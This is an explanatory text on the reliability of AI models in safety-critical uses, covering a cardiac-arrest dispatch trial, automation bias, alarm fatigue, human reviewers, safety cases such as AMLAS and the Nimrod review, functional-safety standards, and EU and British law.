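An emergency dispatcher who recognises that someone's heart has stopped can tell the caller how to start resuscitation before the ambulance arrives. Dispatchers fail to recognise up to a quarter of cardiac arrests during the first call, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation*. Researchers in Copenhagen developed software that transcribes the call and, every second, estimates the probability of a cardiac arrest. In a retrospective study of 108,607 calls, it recognised 84.1% of arrests. Medical researchers call this figure *sensitivity*, another name for recall.

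Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues then tested whether the software helped dispatchers in live calls (*Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, 2021). Over 16 months, they randomly assigned 5,242 calls that the software flagged as suspected cardiac arrests to two groups, and showed dispatchers the alert in only one. After excluding false alerts and other calls, such as those where resuscitation had already begun, they compared 654 confirmed arrests.

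| | Alert shown | Alert hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed arrests | 318 | 336 |
| Recognised by the dispatcher | 296 (93.1%) | 304 (90.5%) |
| Average time to recognition | about 1.7 minutes | about 1.7 minutes |

The difference in recognition could have been due to chance (P = 0.15). Yet the software worked as well as it had on past calls. It recognised 85.0% of the cardiac arrests in the calls it processed, compared with 77.5% for dispatchers, and its alerts came about 20 seconds before dispatchers recognised the arrest. If dispatchers had acted on every alert they saw, they would have recognised the remaining 22 arrests in their group.

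#### Why a good model made no clear difference

An owner therefore can't predict what people will achieve with a model from the accuracy it reaches without them. The trial doesn't establish why the alerts had so little effect, but several explanations are plausible.

Of the alerts shown to dispatchers, 82% were false, so a dispatcher had good reason to keep questioning the caller. Blomberg and colleagues calculate that acting on every alert in both groups would have found 54 more cardiac arrests but required 1,519 more full emergency responses, or about 28 for each extra arrest found. But this would have increased urgent ambulance dispatches by only 2.7%, which a city might consider worthwhile.

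*What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* points out that the software also gave no explanation for its alerts. The researchers said afterwards that they should have given dispatchers more training.

There was also little room for improvement. Dispatchers who saw no alerts already recognised 90.5% of the arrests that the software had flagged, perhaps because calls that are easy for the software are often easy for people. Alerts could have added at most 9.5 percentage points, but the researchers had planned the trial to detect a difference of 10. By a standard calculation, the results are consistent with anything from a drop of about 2 points to a gain of about 7, so there may still be a modest benefit, which could matter a lot to patients.

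The trial included only calls that the software flagged, so it couldn't show whether dispatchers who were used to alerts had become worse at recognising the arrests that the software missed.

Overloaded servers also meant that the software processed only about 75% of all calls. At that rate, it would have flagged only about 64% of all arrests, however well it did in tests.

### Automation bias

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount evidence against it. It can lead people to follow wrong advice (an error of commission) or to overlook a problem because the machine didn't report it (an error of omission).

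*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* describes a 2025 experiment in which people interpreted medical images before and after seeing AI feedback. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong, or by 9.6 points among students. On these figures, the feedback would improve average accuracy unless the AI was wrong in roughly three-quarters of cases, or well over half for students. That average could still hide serious harm if the AI's errors were concentrated in the most dangerous cases.

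Bias can be much stronger when people have first come to trust an AI system. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The experimenters chose the high error rate, so these figures don't predict what would happen in a hospital.

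Other evidence is mixed. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Those four all involved experts doing tasks from their own work, while five of the nine used paid online workers with little reason to be careful. But expertise doesn't always protect people. In *Beyond Recommendations* (2024), pilots had to choose an airport for an emergency diversion. Without AI support, one of eight chose a congested airport without considering the traffic. With an AI system that recommended that airport, three to six of eight did, depending on the version of the system. The groups were so small that only the largest difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

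A crew that stays in a room because its flashover device is silent makes an error of omission. These errors matter most for a device that is supposed to warn people, but many experiments don't test them. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compares participants from the US Military Academy with the general public, acknowledges that its experiment covers only errors of commission.

### Alarms that people stop believing

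People can also rely on a machine too little. After many false alarms, they may start to ignore or silence real ones, which is called *alarm fatigue*.

Before an explosion at the Milford Haven refinery in Wales in 1994, two operators received 275 alarms in ten minutes, according to the Institution of Chemical Engineers' Safety Centre. Operators cancelled alarms because the alarms were a nuisance, without necessarily recognising what they meant. The accident injured 26 people.

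The IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) gives guideline figures for large plants with central control rooms. In steady operation, an operator's console should average about one alarm every ten minutes, and more than two is poor. The reasoning is that an operator needs about ten minutes to assess a problem, correct it and see the readings recover. During an upset, the console should produce no more than ten alarms in any ten minutes. If the two operators at Milford Haven had shared the alarms equally, each would have had nearly 14 times that number.

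An owner has to check both how many alarms people receive and how often each kind is real. If an operator receives one alarm every ten minutes, or 144 a day, a model that raises six more a day would add only about 4% to the operator's workload. But if nearly all six are false, the operator may still learn to ignore that model.

In the Copenhagen trial, a controlled test of how people respond to mostly false alerts, the alerts had no clear effect. But the trial compared alerts with no alerts, so it can't show that false alarms were the reason. An experiment could test that by giving several groups the same real alerts mixed with different numbers of false ones.

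### How much credit a reviewer deserves

Operators also make mistakes, though people often claim that having a human in the loop makes an unreliable model acceptable. As in the earlier tank example, British guidance normally assumes that an operator fails to respond correctly to one demand in ten. HSE's *Control systems* allows a company to claim a failure rate of one in 100 at best, and only if it takes exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training, and regularly checks that these still work.

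If a company claims that an operator's response to an alarm reduces risk more than tenfold, HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* classes the alarm and the response as part of a safety instrumented system. The company then has to meet the same standard as for an automatic shutdown. The alarm should be independent of the ordinary control system, and the operator needs simple written instructions that require the same response every time.

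What the reviewer sees matters even more than how careful they are. If the reviewer checks every case using separate information, and either the reviewer or the model can trigger protection, then

share of dangers missed = model's miss rate × share of the model's misses that the reviewer also misses

If the reviewer sees only the model's alarms and has to confirm each one, then

share of dangers missed = model's miss rate + (1 − model's miss rate) × share of real alarms that the reviewer dismisses

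The table applies these formulas to the tank model that misses 8 overfills in 100, leaving out faults in the valve.

| Arrangement | Overfills missed per 100 |
|---|---|
| Model alone | 8 |
| Reviewer checks every filling with a separate gauge and misses 1 in 10 | 0.8 |
| The same, but the reviewer misses 1 in 100 | 0.08 |
| Reviewer trusts the model too much and overlooks half of its misses | 4 |
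| Reviewer sees only alarms and dismisses 1 in 10 real ones | 17.2 |

If the limit is one missed overfill in 200, only the reviewer who misses one in 100 is good enough. A reviewer who sees only alarms more than doubles the misses, because they can dismiss a correct alarm but can't raise a missing one. This kind of review can still be worthwhile for removing false alarms, as with wildfire cameras, but it shouldn't be counted as reducing misses.

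Having someone check everything is often impractical. At two seconds an image, checking the 1.44 million images that 1,000 wildfire cameras take each day would take 100 people working eight-hour shifts. Checking a random sample of the images that raised no alarm is feasible and provides an estimate of the miss rate, but it finds few of the missed fires in time.

A reviewer, like any other protection, counts as a safeguard only if they are independent of whatever caused the danger (slides from the Health and Safety Laboratory, part of HSE, 2016). For example, an operator who sends petrol to the wrong tank and must also respond to that tank's alarm could dismiss it because they believe the petrol is going elsewhere. UKOPA reports that after Buncefield, British regulators concluded that overfill protection should be fully automatic to avoid common-cause failures of this kind.

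A human reviewer can make a mediocre model acceptable if they have a separate gauge and plenty of time, but not if they only approve the model's alarms.

### Helping people catch mistakes

Whether to rely on a person should depend on how quickly a failure could develop. Bainbridge accepted manual shutdown if the operator could safely take several minutes to work out what was happening. For failures that develop within seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response, and thought that a plant shouldn't be built without one if the consequences of failure would be unacceptable.

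When there is time, people can make their own decision before they see the machine's answer. Research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026) found that this reduces over-reliance. A refinery inspector could assess a pump before seeing the model's prediction, but a dispatcher doesn't have time to do this when a patient's heart has stopped.

Designers can also make the machine's answer easy to check. In an experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions and were less likely to correct wrong ones when doing so took extra effort. Explanations are less dependable. *Trusting the Tool* found that they can increase over-reliance, but that they reduced it when checking the answer was easy compared with doing the task alone. A leak detector could show the operator the suspicious part of the image beside a separate gas reading, and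 let the operator reject the alarm with one click.

Bainbridge suggested that operators preserve their skills by controlling the process by hand for a short time on every shift, or by practising on a simulator if that isn't possible. A basic simulator can teach how a process behaves, but operators need a realistic one to learn fast reactions. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so she recommended teaching general strategies instead of responses to particular faults.

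A plant could also test whether its staff still notice errors. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) proposes planting mistakes in an AI system's output and recording whether people report them. The method is unproven, and Bainbridge warned that artificially increasing a computer's failures would make operators distrust the computer. Running the drills on a simulator could reduce that problem and would keep false readings out of a working plant.

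Simulators can also test people and software together before a plant depends on them. In *Managing the unexpected*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025) had 92 people, mostly chemical engineering students, deal with faults in a simulated formaldehyde plant. Four groups of 23 had different combinations of alarm filtering, on-screen procedures and AI advice. The researchers also recorded behaviour such as reaction times and how often people opened the procedures, and some of these records helped predict whether a person would handle the alarm successfully. Plants already store much of this information and could use it to detect when an operator needs help, without requiring eye trackers.

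## Safety cases, standards and law

Tests, monitors, backups and trained operators each supply part of the evidence that a system is safe. In many hazardous industries, the company combines this evidence in a *safety case*, a structured argument that the system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain began to require safety cases for offshore oil and gas platforms after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988.

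### Claim, argument and evidence

A safety case starts with a *claim*, such as "the overfill function fails on no more than one demand in 200". The *evidence* might be a record of 598 staged overfills without a failure. The *argument* is the reasoning that links the record to the claim. It has to show that the staged overfills resembled real ones, that someone judged every result correctly and that the model has not changed since. Each of these is a smaller claim that needs its own evidence.

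In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) distinguish measured claims, such as "the model passed 598 tests", from useful ones, such as "the model will protect this tank". Inferring the second from the first requires a theory of what the tests reveal. Engineers have such theories for conventional code. They know, for example, what a certain kind of coverage test shows about code that can never run, but Bloomfield and Rushby find that AI evaluation still needs theories of this kind.

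### A satellite that looks for wildfires

Researchers at the University of York developed a method called AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) for building safety cases for learned components. It has six stages, in which developers define the component's role, set its safety requirements, assemble the data, train the model, verify it and integrate it into the larger system. Each stage produces part of the safety argument and the evidence for it. If the evidence is insufficient, the developers go back to an earlier stage.

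The University of York's *Defining understanding requirements* gives an example that corresponds to the first two stages. A small satellite uses a learned model to find fires in its own images and sends alerts to the emergency services.

#### Two hazards and their requirements

The example's two hazards are that the emergency services miss a fire or go to one that doesn't exist. The developers derived four requirements for the whole service and assigned three of them to the model.

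| Requirement for the service | Requirement for the model |
|---|---|
| Locate a visible fire to within 200 metres | Mark only points less than 6 pixels (180 metres) outside the real fire |
| Report a visible fire within 3 hours of its start | None, because this depends on the number of satellites |
| Identify 95% of visible fires in the images | Identify 95% of fires that meet a published detection threshold |
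| Raise false alarms no more often than the current alert service | Report a fire in no more than 52 fire-free images a month |

These requirements treat misses and false alarms separately. The limit on false alarms comes from current practice, so the satellite must not raise them more often than the service people already use. The University of York explains that more frequent false alarms could divert fire crews, or lead operators to ignore real fires or switch the system off.

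The two sets of requirements also leave little margin for error. The model's 180 metres leaves 20 metres, less than one pixel, for errors in matching the image to the map. The developers assume that this matching is correct. The model and the service have the same 95% target, which leaves no room for losses in later steps. If the model finds 95% of fires and the software that decides on alerts passes on 99% of those, the service identifies only 94%.

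The model also has to keep up with the satellite. Each image covers about 63 by 47 kilometres, and the satellite moves over the ground at 7.14 kilometres a second. It crosses the shorter side in 6.6 seconds, so the limit of five seconds per image is short enough.

#### The data

In the third stage of AMLAS, developers check whether the data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. The satellite's developers listed the conditions the data should cover, including five types of land, three sizes of fire and five levels of cloud. The model has to meet its requirements in all of these conditions. If most of the training images show grassland, the developers need to add enough images of urban and industrial fires.

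Accuracy is harder to check, because it depends on who or what labelled the images. The model's 95% target counts only fires that meet a threshold other researchers developed for images from the Landsat 8 satellite. If the training labels use the same threshold, the model learns to classify any fire the threshold misses as no fire, and a test with labels from that source would count this mistake as a correct answer. Comparing a sample of the labels with fire-service records would show how often the labels miss fires.

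#### Training and testing

In the fourth stage, the developers record why they chose a particular kind of model and how they trained it. In the fifth, other people verify the model with data that the developers have not seen.

By the formula for tests without a failure, the verifiers need the model to detect all of 59 test fires to show, with 95% confidence, that it finds at least 95% of fires. The developers' list has 22 conditions within the satellite's scope, so testing each one separately takes at most 1,298 fires. It takes fewer in practice because one fire can count towards several conditions, such as large, summer and urban fires.

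The conditions also form 1,800 combinations, such as a small urban fire under heavy cloud on a winter morning. Testing each one to the same standard would take 106,200 fires. The verifiers therefore have to argue that certain conditions don't interact, for example that the season makes no difference to how well the model performs under cloud. An assessor should look closely at that part of the case.

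#### Conditions of use

In the final stage, the developers integrate the model into the satellite, test it on the real hardware and decide how to monitor it. They also have to tell the fire service when not to rely on it.

The satellite's scope excludes fires at night, in deserts and at sea, as well as faint fires and those smaller than 30 by 30 metres. A fire that starts at 8 p.m. could burn for about 11 hours before the satellite can detect it in daylight. The three-hour requirement covers only "visible" fires, so the satellite could meet every requirement and still give no warning that night. A fire service that has heard about the 95% figure but not these exclusions might stop its night patrols. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend giving users a short statement of why a system is safe and where they should use it, because a full safety case is often too long for them to read.

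### Where AI assurance might go wrong

Bloomfield and Rushby, who work on the assurance of critical systems such as aircraft controls, describe three ways AI assurance might fail. It might address the wrong risks, use methods that are too weak, or fail to explain its claims to the public and others affected.

Bloomfield and Rushby's main example of a missed risk comes from aviation. They say that no accident of a modern aircraft has come from a failure to check that software met its safety requirements. The mistakes were in the requirements or in the hazard analysis behind them. Before the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, the aircraft's designers had not dealt with the danger that a single faulty sensor could cause automatic software to push the nose down. More tests against the same requirements would not have exposed that danger.

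The US aviation regulator certifies aircraft, engines and propellers, but never software by itself, because the hazards depend on where the software is used. The maker of a general-purpose language model doesn't know whether a customer will use it to write letters or to advise a refinery, so the refinery has to do its own hazard analysis.

The two researchers also consider current AI tests much too weak for critical uses. These include random tests and *red-teaming*, in which people try to make a model misbehave. When a test reveals a problem, developers often adjust the model itself, which the researchers compare to a fox guarding the henhouse. They would add an independent monitor that engineers can check thoroughly. They were writing about the safety frameworks that governments and AI companies had in 2024, which dealt mainly with misuse of very capable models. Those frameworks understandably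 omitted the methods of plant engineering, but they are not a substitute for those methods in a plant.

They want a safety case to state separately how safe the system is and how confident the assessor is in that judgement. An assessor who is 95% confident should expect to be wrong one time in 20. That error rate may be acceptable for a warning light but not for a reactor shutdown.

### Looking for support instead of doubt

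People who write a safety case usually want the system approved, so they tend to look for evidence in its favour. Leveson has criticised safety cases for this and argues that analysts should instead try to show that a system is unsafe.

The best-known example is the Nimrod, a British military patrol aircraft. On 2 September 2006, one caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after mid-air refuelling, and all 14 people on board died. Leaking fuel had probably ignited on a hot-air pipe. The manufacturer BAE Systems and the Ministry of Defence had drawn up a safety case for the fleet between 2001 and 2005, with the company QinetiQ as independent adviser.

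In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the fire hazard and prevented the loss of the aircraft. The people involved assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and they treated the safety case as paperwork. BAE Systems presented its part as finished when over 40% of the hazards were still open and another 30% were unclassified. Haddon-Cave suggested renaming the safety case a "risk case" to encourage a different attitude.

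Supporters of safety cases reply that authors must look for counter-arguments and record them. Bloomfield and Rushby call a recorded doubt about any part of the argument a *defeater*. For the satellite, a defeater might be "all the test images with heavy cloud show the same three fires". The authors must either refute it, perhaps with images of more fires, or openly accept the remaining risk. The defeater stays on file so a later assessor can see how they answered it. Someone else can also write a *counter-case*, which argues that the system is unsafe.

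Evidence needs the same scepticism. A useful test is to compare how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true and if it were false:

strength of evidence = chance of this evidence if the claim is true / chance of this evidence if the claim is false

Suppose the claim is that an overfill model works reliably with ice on its sensor. A hundred passes in summer are just as likely if the claim is false, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the tests are no evidence for the claim. If an unreliable model would fail half of all icy tests, it would pass ten in a row only about once in 1,000 attempts, so ten icy passes are strong evidence for the claim.

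This answers the criticism well, but writing down doubts can become paperwork too. The Nimrod safety case had an independent adviser and still failed. Defeaters help most when the people who propose them know the plant, don't depend on the project's success and can delay approval.

Bloomfield and Rushby also say that a claim should be accepted only if nobody can conceive of new information that would change that judgement. Few claims about a large neural network could meet this standard, though a claim that a simple monitor closes a valve at a certain level might.

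### Keeping the case true in service

A safety case can become false if the plant changes after it is written, for example if a gauge starts to stick, as at Buncefield. Each important assumption needs a person who checks it and a limit at which the company reopens the case. Suppose a tank's safety case assumes that the overfill switch will have to act once in ten years on average, but it has to act three times in two years. If the assumption were right, the probability of needing it three or more times in two years would be only about one in 900. The company should revise its estimate of how often the switch is needed, even if the switch worked every time.

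A *proof test* is a periodic test for hidden faults in a protective device. The owner of a smoke camera needs two such tests. Replaying stored images shows whether the software still gives the same results, but it can't reveal dirt on the lens. Releasing artificial smoke in front of the camera also tests the lens, the connection and the alarm.

Drift checks look for gradual changes between proof tests. False alarms are easy to count. If the satellite normally raises 52 a month, 75 or more would occur by chance less than once in 500 months, so a count that high probably means something has changed. To count misses, the operator needs a separate record of fires, as with wildfire cameras. If that record shows 40 fires in a month and the satellite missed six, it has probably fallen below its 95% detection target, because a model that just meets the target would miss six or more only about once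 in 70 months.

Retraining a model also reopens its safety case. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a report for Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, states that any change to the training process is likely to require complete revalidation. Even the order of the training examples can affect the result.

The National Academies committee, however, wants systems in unpredictable surroundings to keep learning from new situations. Its report describes an outer loop in which developers detect something unfamiliar, collect data on it and retrain the model. Frequent retraining would conflict with complete revalidation, but an owner can collect unfamiliar cases continuously and release a new model only once a year. The new version can run in shadow mode while the old one stays in control. If an unfamiliar case is dangerous, the owner can narrow the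 conditions of use immediately.

Near-miss reports provide evidence about whether the assumptions in a safety case hold. A sticking gauge, an alarm that an operator silenced or a model that recognised smoke two minutes late may cause no harm, but each can show that an assumption was wrong. The reports are useful only if they reach someone with the authority to change the safety case or stop the system.

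### The standards and their status

Developers can support part of a safety case by following an established standard, but most of the relevant documents on AI in safety functions are unfinished or only advisory.

| Document | What it does | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Describes risks and methods for AI in and around safety functions, without setting requirements | Published in January 2024 |
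| ISO/IEC TS 22440, parts 1 to 3 | Will provide requirements, guidance and examples | In preparation |
| IEC 61508, third edition | Will replace the general functional safety standard of 2010 | In the final stages of approval |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Helps developers argue that AI in road vehicles is free of unreasonable risk | Published in 2024 |

TR 5469 classifies AI by how it affects a safety function. The levels below are from ISO/IEC, with examples for a fuel tank.

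| Usage level | Role of the AI | Tank example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Can make decisions in the safety system | A model closes the inlet valve |
| A2 | Is in the safety system but makes no decisions | A model checks the health of the level switch |
| B1 and B2 | Helps only to develop the safety system | A program drafts or checks the shutdown logic |
| C | Is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly | A learned controller changes how often the switch has to act |
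| D | Is outside and fully separated | A model forecasts next month's deliveries |

The report also sorts AI technology into three classes. Developers can build and review Class I technology under existing safety standards. The standards are not enough for Class II, but other methods can fill the gaps. Nobody knows of suitable methods for Class III.

The TS 22440 series is meant to turn this description into requirements. Developers will use the first part together with existing functional safety standards, according to the ISO/IEC scope. The comment period for a draft of the third part, which contains examples, closed in April 2026 (ISO/IEC schedule). In a talk on the series, the safety consultancy exida acknowledged that the work is taking longer than first expected, and asked whether the proposed methods are adequate or whether crucial ones are still to be discovered.

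The third edition of IEC 61508 will not fill this gap by itself. The 2010 edition recommends against using AI to correct software faults at SIL 2 and above. According to the foreword of the draft of the new first part, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), the scope now includes a clarification on AI, human factors and security, but that part limits the related requirements to hazard and risk analysis and refers readers to outside guidance. The final text of the software part was ready in June 2026, and IEC planned to circulate it for a last vote in late August. If the vote succeeds, the edition could appear around the end of the year.

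ISO/PAS 8800 is further along but applies only to road vehicles. Adelard considers its principles useful in other fields. The specification covers faults and *output insufficiencies*, where a model works as designed but its output isn't good enough, as when a camera system doesn't recognise a pedestrian in fog.

A draft amendment in CENELEC's *Railway Applications* (2026) adds guidance on AI tools that help people write and test software. The European committee behind the draft decided not to relax the existing provisions on AI in safety functions, because the field lacks mature, widely accepted standards for verifying such AI.

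### Can a learned component support a SIL claim?

No generally accepted way yet exists to claim a SIL for a typical learned component, such as a neural network that recognises smoke. TR 5469 sets no requirements that an assessor could certify against, and TS 22440 is unfinished. A low probability of failure on demand (PFD) calculated from tests isn't enough, because a SIL also requires control of systematic failures.

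Simple models may be an exception. According to ISO/IEC, developers can show that a model is compatible with functional safety requirements if it captures a known scientific relationship and is transparent and sufficiently complete. A formula that calculates the level in a tank from the pressure at the bottom could qualify, even if a program fitted its two constants to data. Engineers can check the formula against physics over its whole range.

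Adelard similarly concludes that nobody can currently show that AI components in nuclear plants reach the reliability expected of conventional technology. A British nuclear safety case for a computer system normally rests on excellent production and an independent assessment, and AI weakens both. Good development practice removes fewer faults when nobody can trace a requirement to a part of the model, and independent assessors can often only test the model from outside.

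Adelard doesn't recommend banning AI. A company would have to show that the plant can tolerate the model's failures, or can detect them and recover, and that the benefits outweigh the remaining risk. The report suggests starting with systems that have only limited control and considers it unlikely that anyone could justify a model that keeps learning during operation. (Bloomfield was also an author of Adelard's 2021 study for the regulator, so the report's agreement with his own papers is not fully independent support.)

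The National Academies committee found in 2025 that current learned components fall short of safety-critical standards because their statistical methods give too little weight to rare events. It wants developers to verify accuracy in every part of the operating conditions and to set stricter error limits where errors would do more harm. It also suggests that a separate team write its own data requirements and collect its own test data. If two teams independently list the same conditions, that is some evidence the list is complete. The committee accepts that some assumptions, such as whether a detector will recognise unfamiliar objects, can't be checked before the system is in use.

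For now, a plant owner who needs a safety integrity level (SIL) can claim it for a conventional switch or monitor and leave the learned model out of the claim. The model can still reduce how often that device has to act.

### European Union law

#### Which uses are high-risk

The EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, places extensive duties on *high-risk* AI systems. A system is high-risk if it is a *safety component* of a product that is covered by one of the EU safety laws listed in the Act and needs independent approval before sale. A safety component is a part that performs a safety function or whose failure endangers people or property. In the text adopted in 2024, the listed laws cover machinery, personal protective equipment and equipment for explosive atmospheres, among other products. A flashover warning built into a firefighter's protective suit could therefore be high-risk.

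The Act also lists particular uses, including safety components in the management of road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. The Act's introduction gives fire-alarm controls in cloud computing centres as an example. Another entry covers AI that evaluates emergency calls, dispatches fire, police and medical services, or sets their priorities. The Copenhagen software that listens for cardiac arrests would fall under this entry. A wildfire camera that only shows possible smoke to a dispatcher is a less clear case, but software that ranks the alerts by urgency probably counts as setting priorities.

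Petrol isn't in the list of supplies, so overfill protection at a depot like Buncefield would count as high-risk only if the equipment came under one of the product laws, even though its failure could cause a much larger accident than a failure in many of the listed uses.

#### An "appropriate" level of accuracy

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently throughout their life. Providers must state in the instructions how accurate the system is and how they measured its accuracy. Systems must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, for example through backups. Other articles require representative data, testing against thresholds set in advance, and human oversight that takes automation bias into account.

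The Act sets no figure for any of this. That is reasonable, because a single figure would make little sense for both a call-handling program and a valve controller. But the omission allows a provider to declare 99.9% accuracy for a detector that misses half of all dangers. Technical standards can explain how to measure accuracy, but the required figure still depends on the hazard and the other protections. A buyer should ask for the miss rate in each important condition, whatever accuracy figure the instructions give.

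Providers must report serious incidents, normally within 15 days, or within 10 if someone may have died because of the system. A serious incident involves actual harm, such as injury, serious damage or disruption of critical infrastructure. A tank gauge that sticks 13 times without an overflow would not count, so companies need their own system for reporting near misses.

#### Machinery and the new dates

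The Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) applies from 20 January 2027. It requires an independent body to assess safety components that use machine learning and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". Machines with such behaviour must stay within their defined task and space, and people must be able to correct them at any time. The control system must record data about safety decisions and keep it for a year. It is debatable whether "self-evolving" covers a model that developers train once and then freeze, as most industrial developers would. A manufacturer who decides it doesn't might avoid the independent assessment, unless another provision requires it.

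The AI Act's high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the listed uses and a year later for safety components of products. The Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. From January 2027 until at least August 2028, new machines with learned safety components will therefore have to meet the Machinery Regulation but not the AI Act's high-risk duties. The postponement gives the standards committees more time, but emergency services may buy AI systems in the meantime without the protections the Act was supposed to provide.

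### Britain

British law relies less on lists of AI uses. The operator of a hazardous site must reduce risk to as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), whatever technology it uses. Operators of the largest fuel depots and chemical plants must also send the regulator a safety report, which is much like a safety case. An operator that uses a model to close a petrol tank's valve therefore has to justify doing so, even if no law mentions AI. Depot operators in the EU have similar duties under the Seveso III Directive, the major-accident law on which the British rules are based.

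Under the AI Act, most duties fall on the provider, who knows how the model was trained but may know little about a particular tank. In Britain, the main duty falls on the site operator, who knows the tank but may be unable to get the training data or notice of updates from the supplier. An operator can get some of this information through the purchase contract, for example by asking for test results in each condition.

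British law also uses general terms, such as "reasonably practicable", which is no more exact than "appropriate". But British regulators publish guidance with accident frequencies that a company can use to calculate the probability of failure on demand (PFD) its overfill protection needs to achieve. The guidance does not give a more lenient figure for protection that uses AI.
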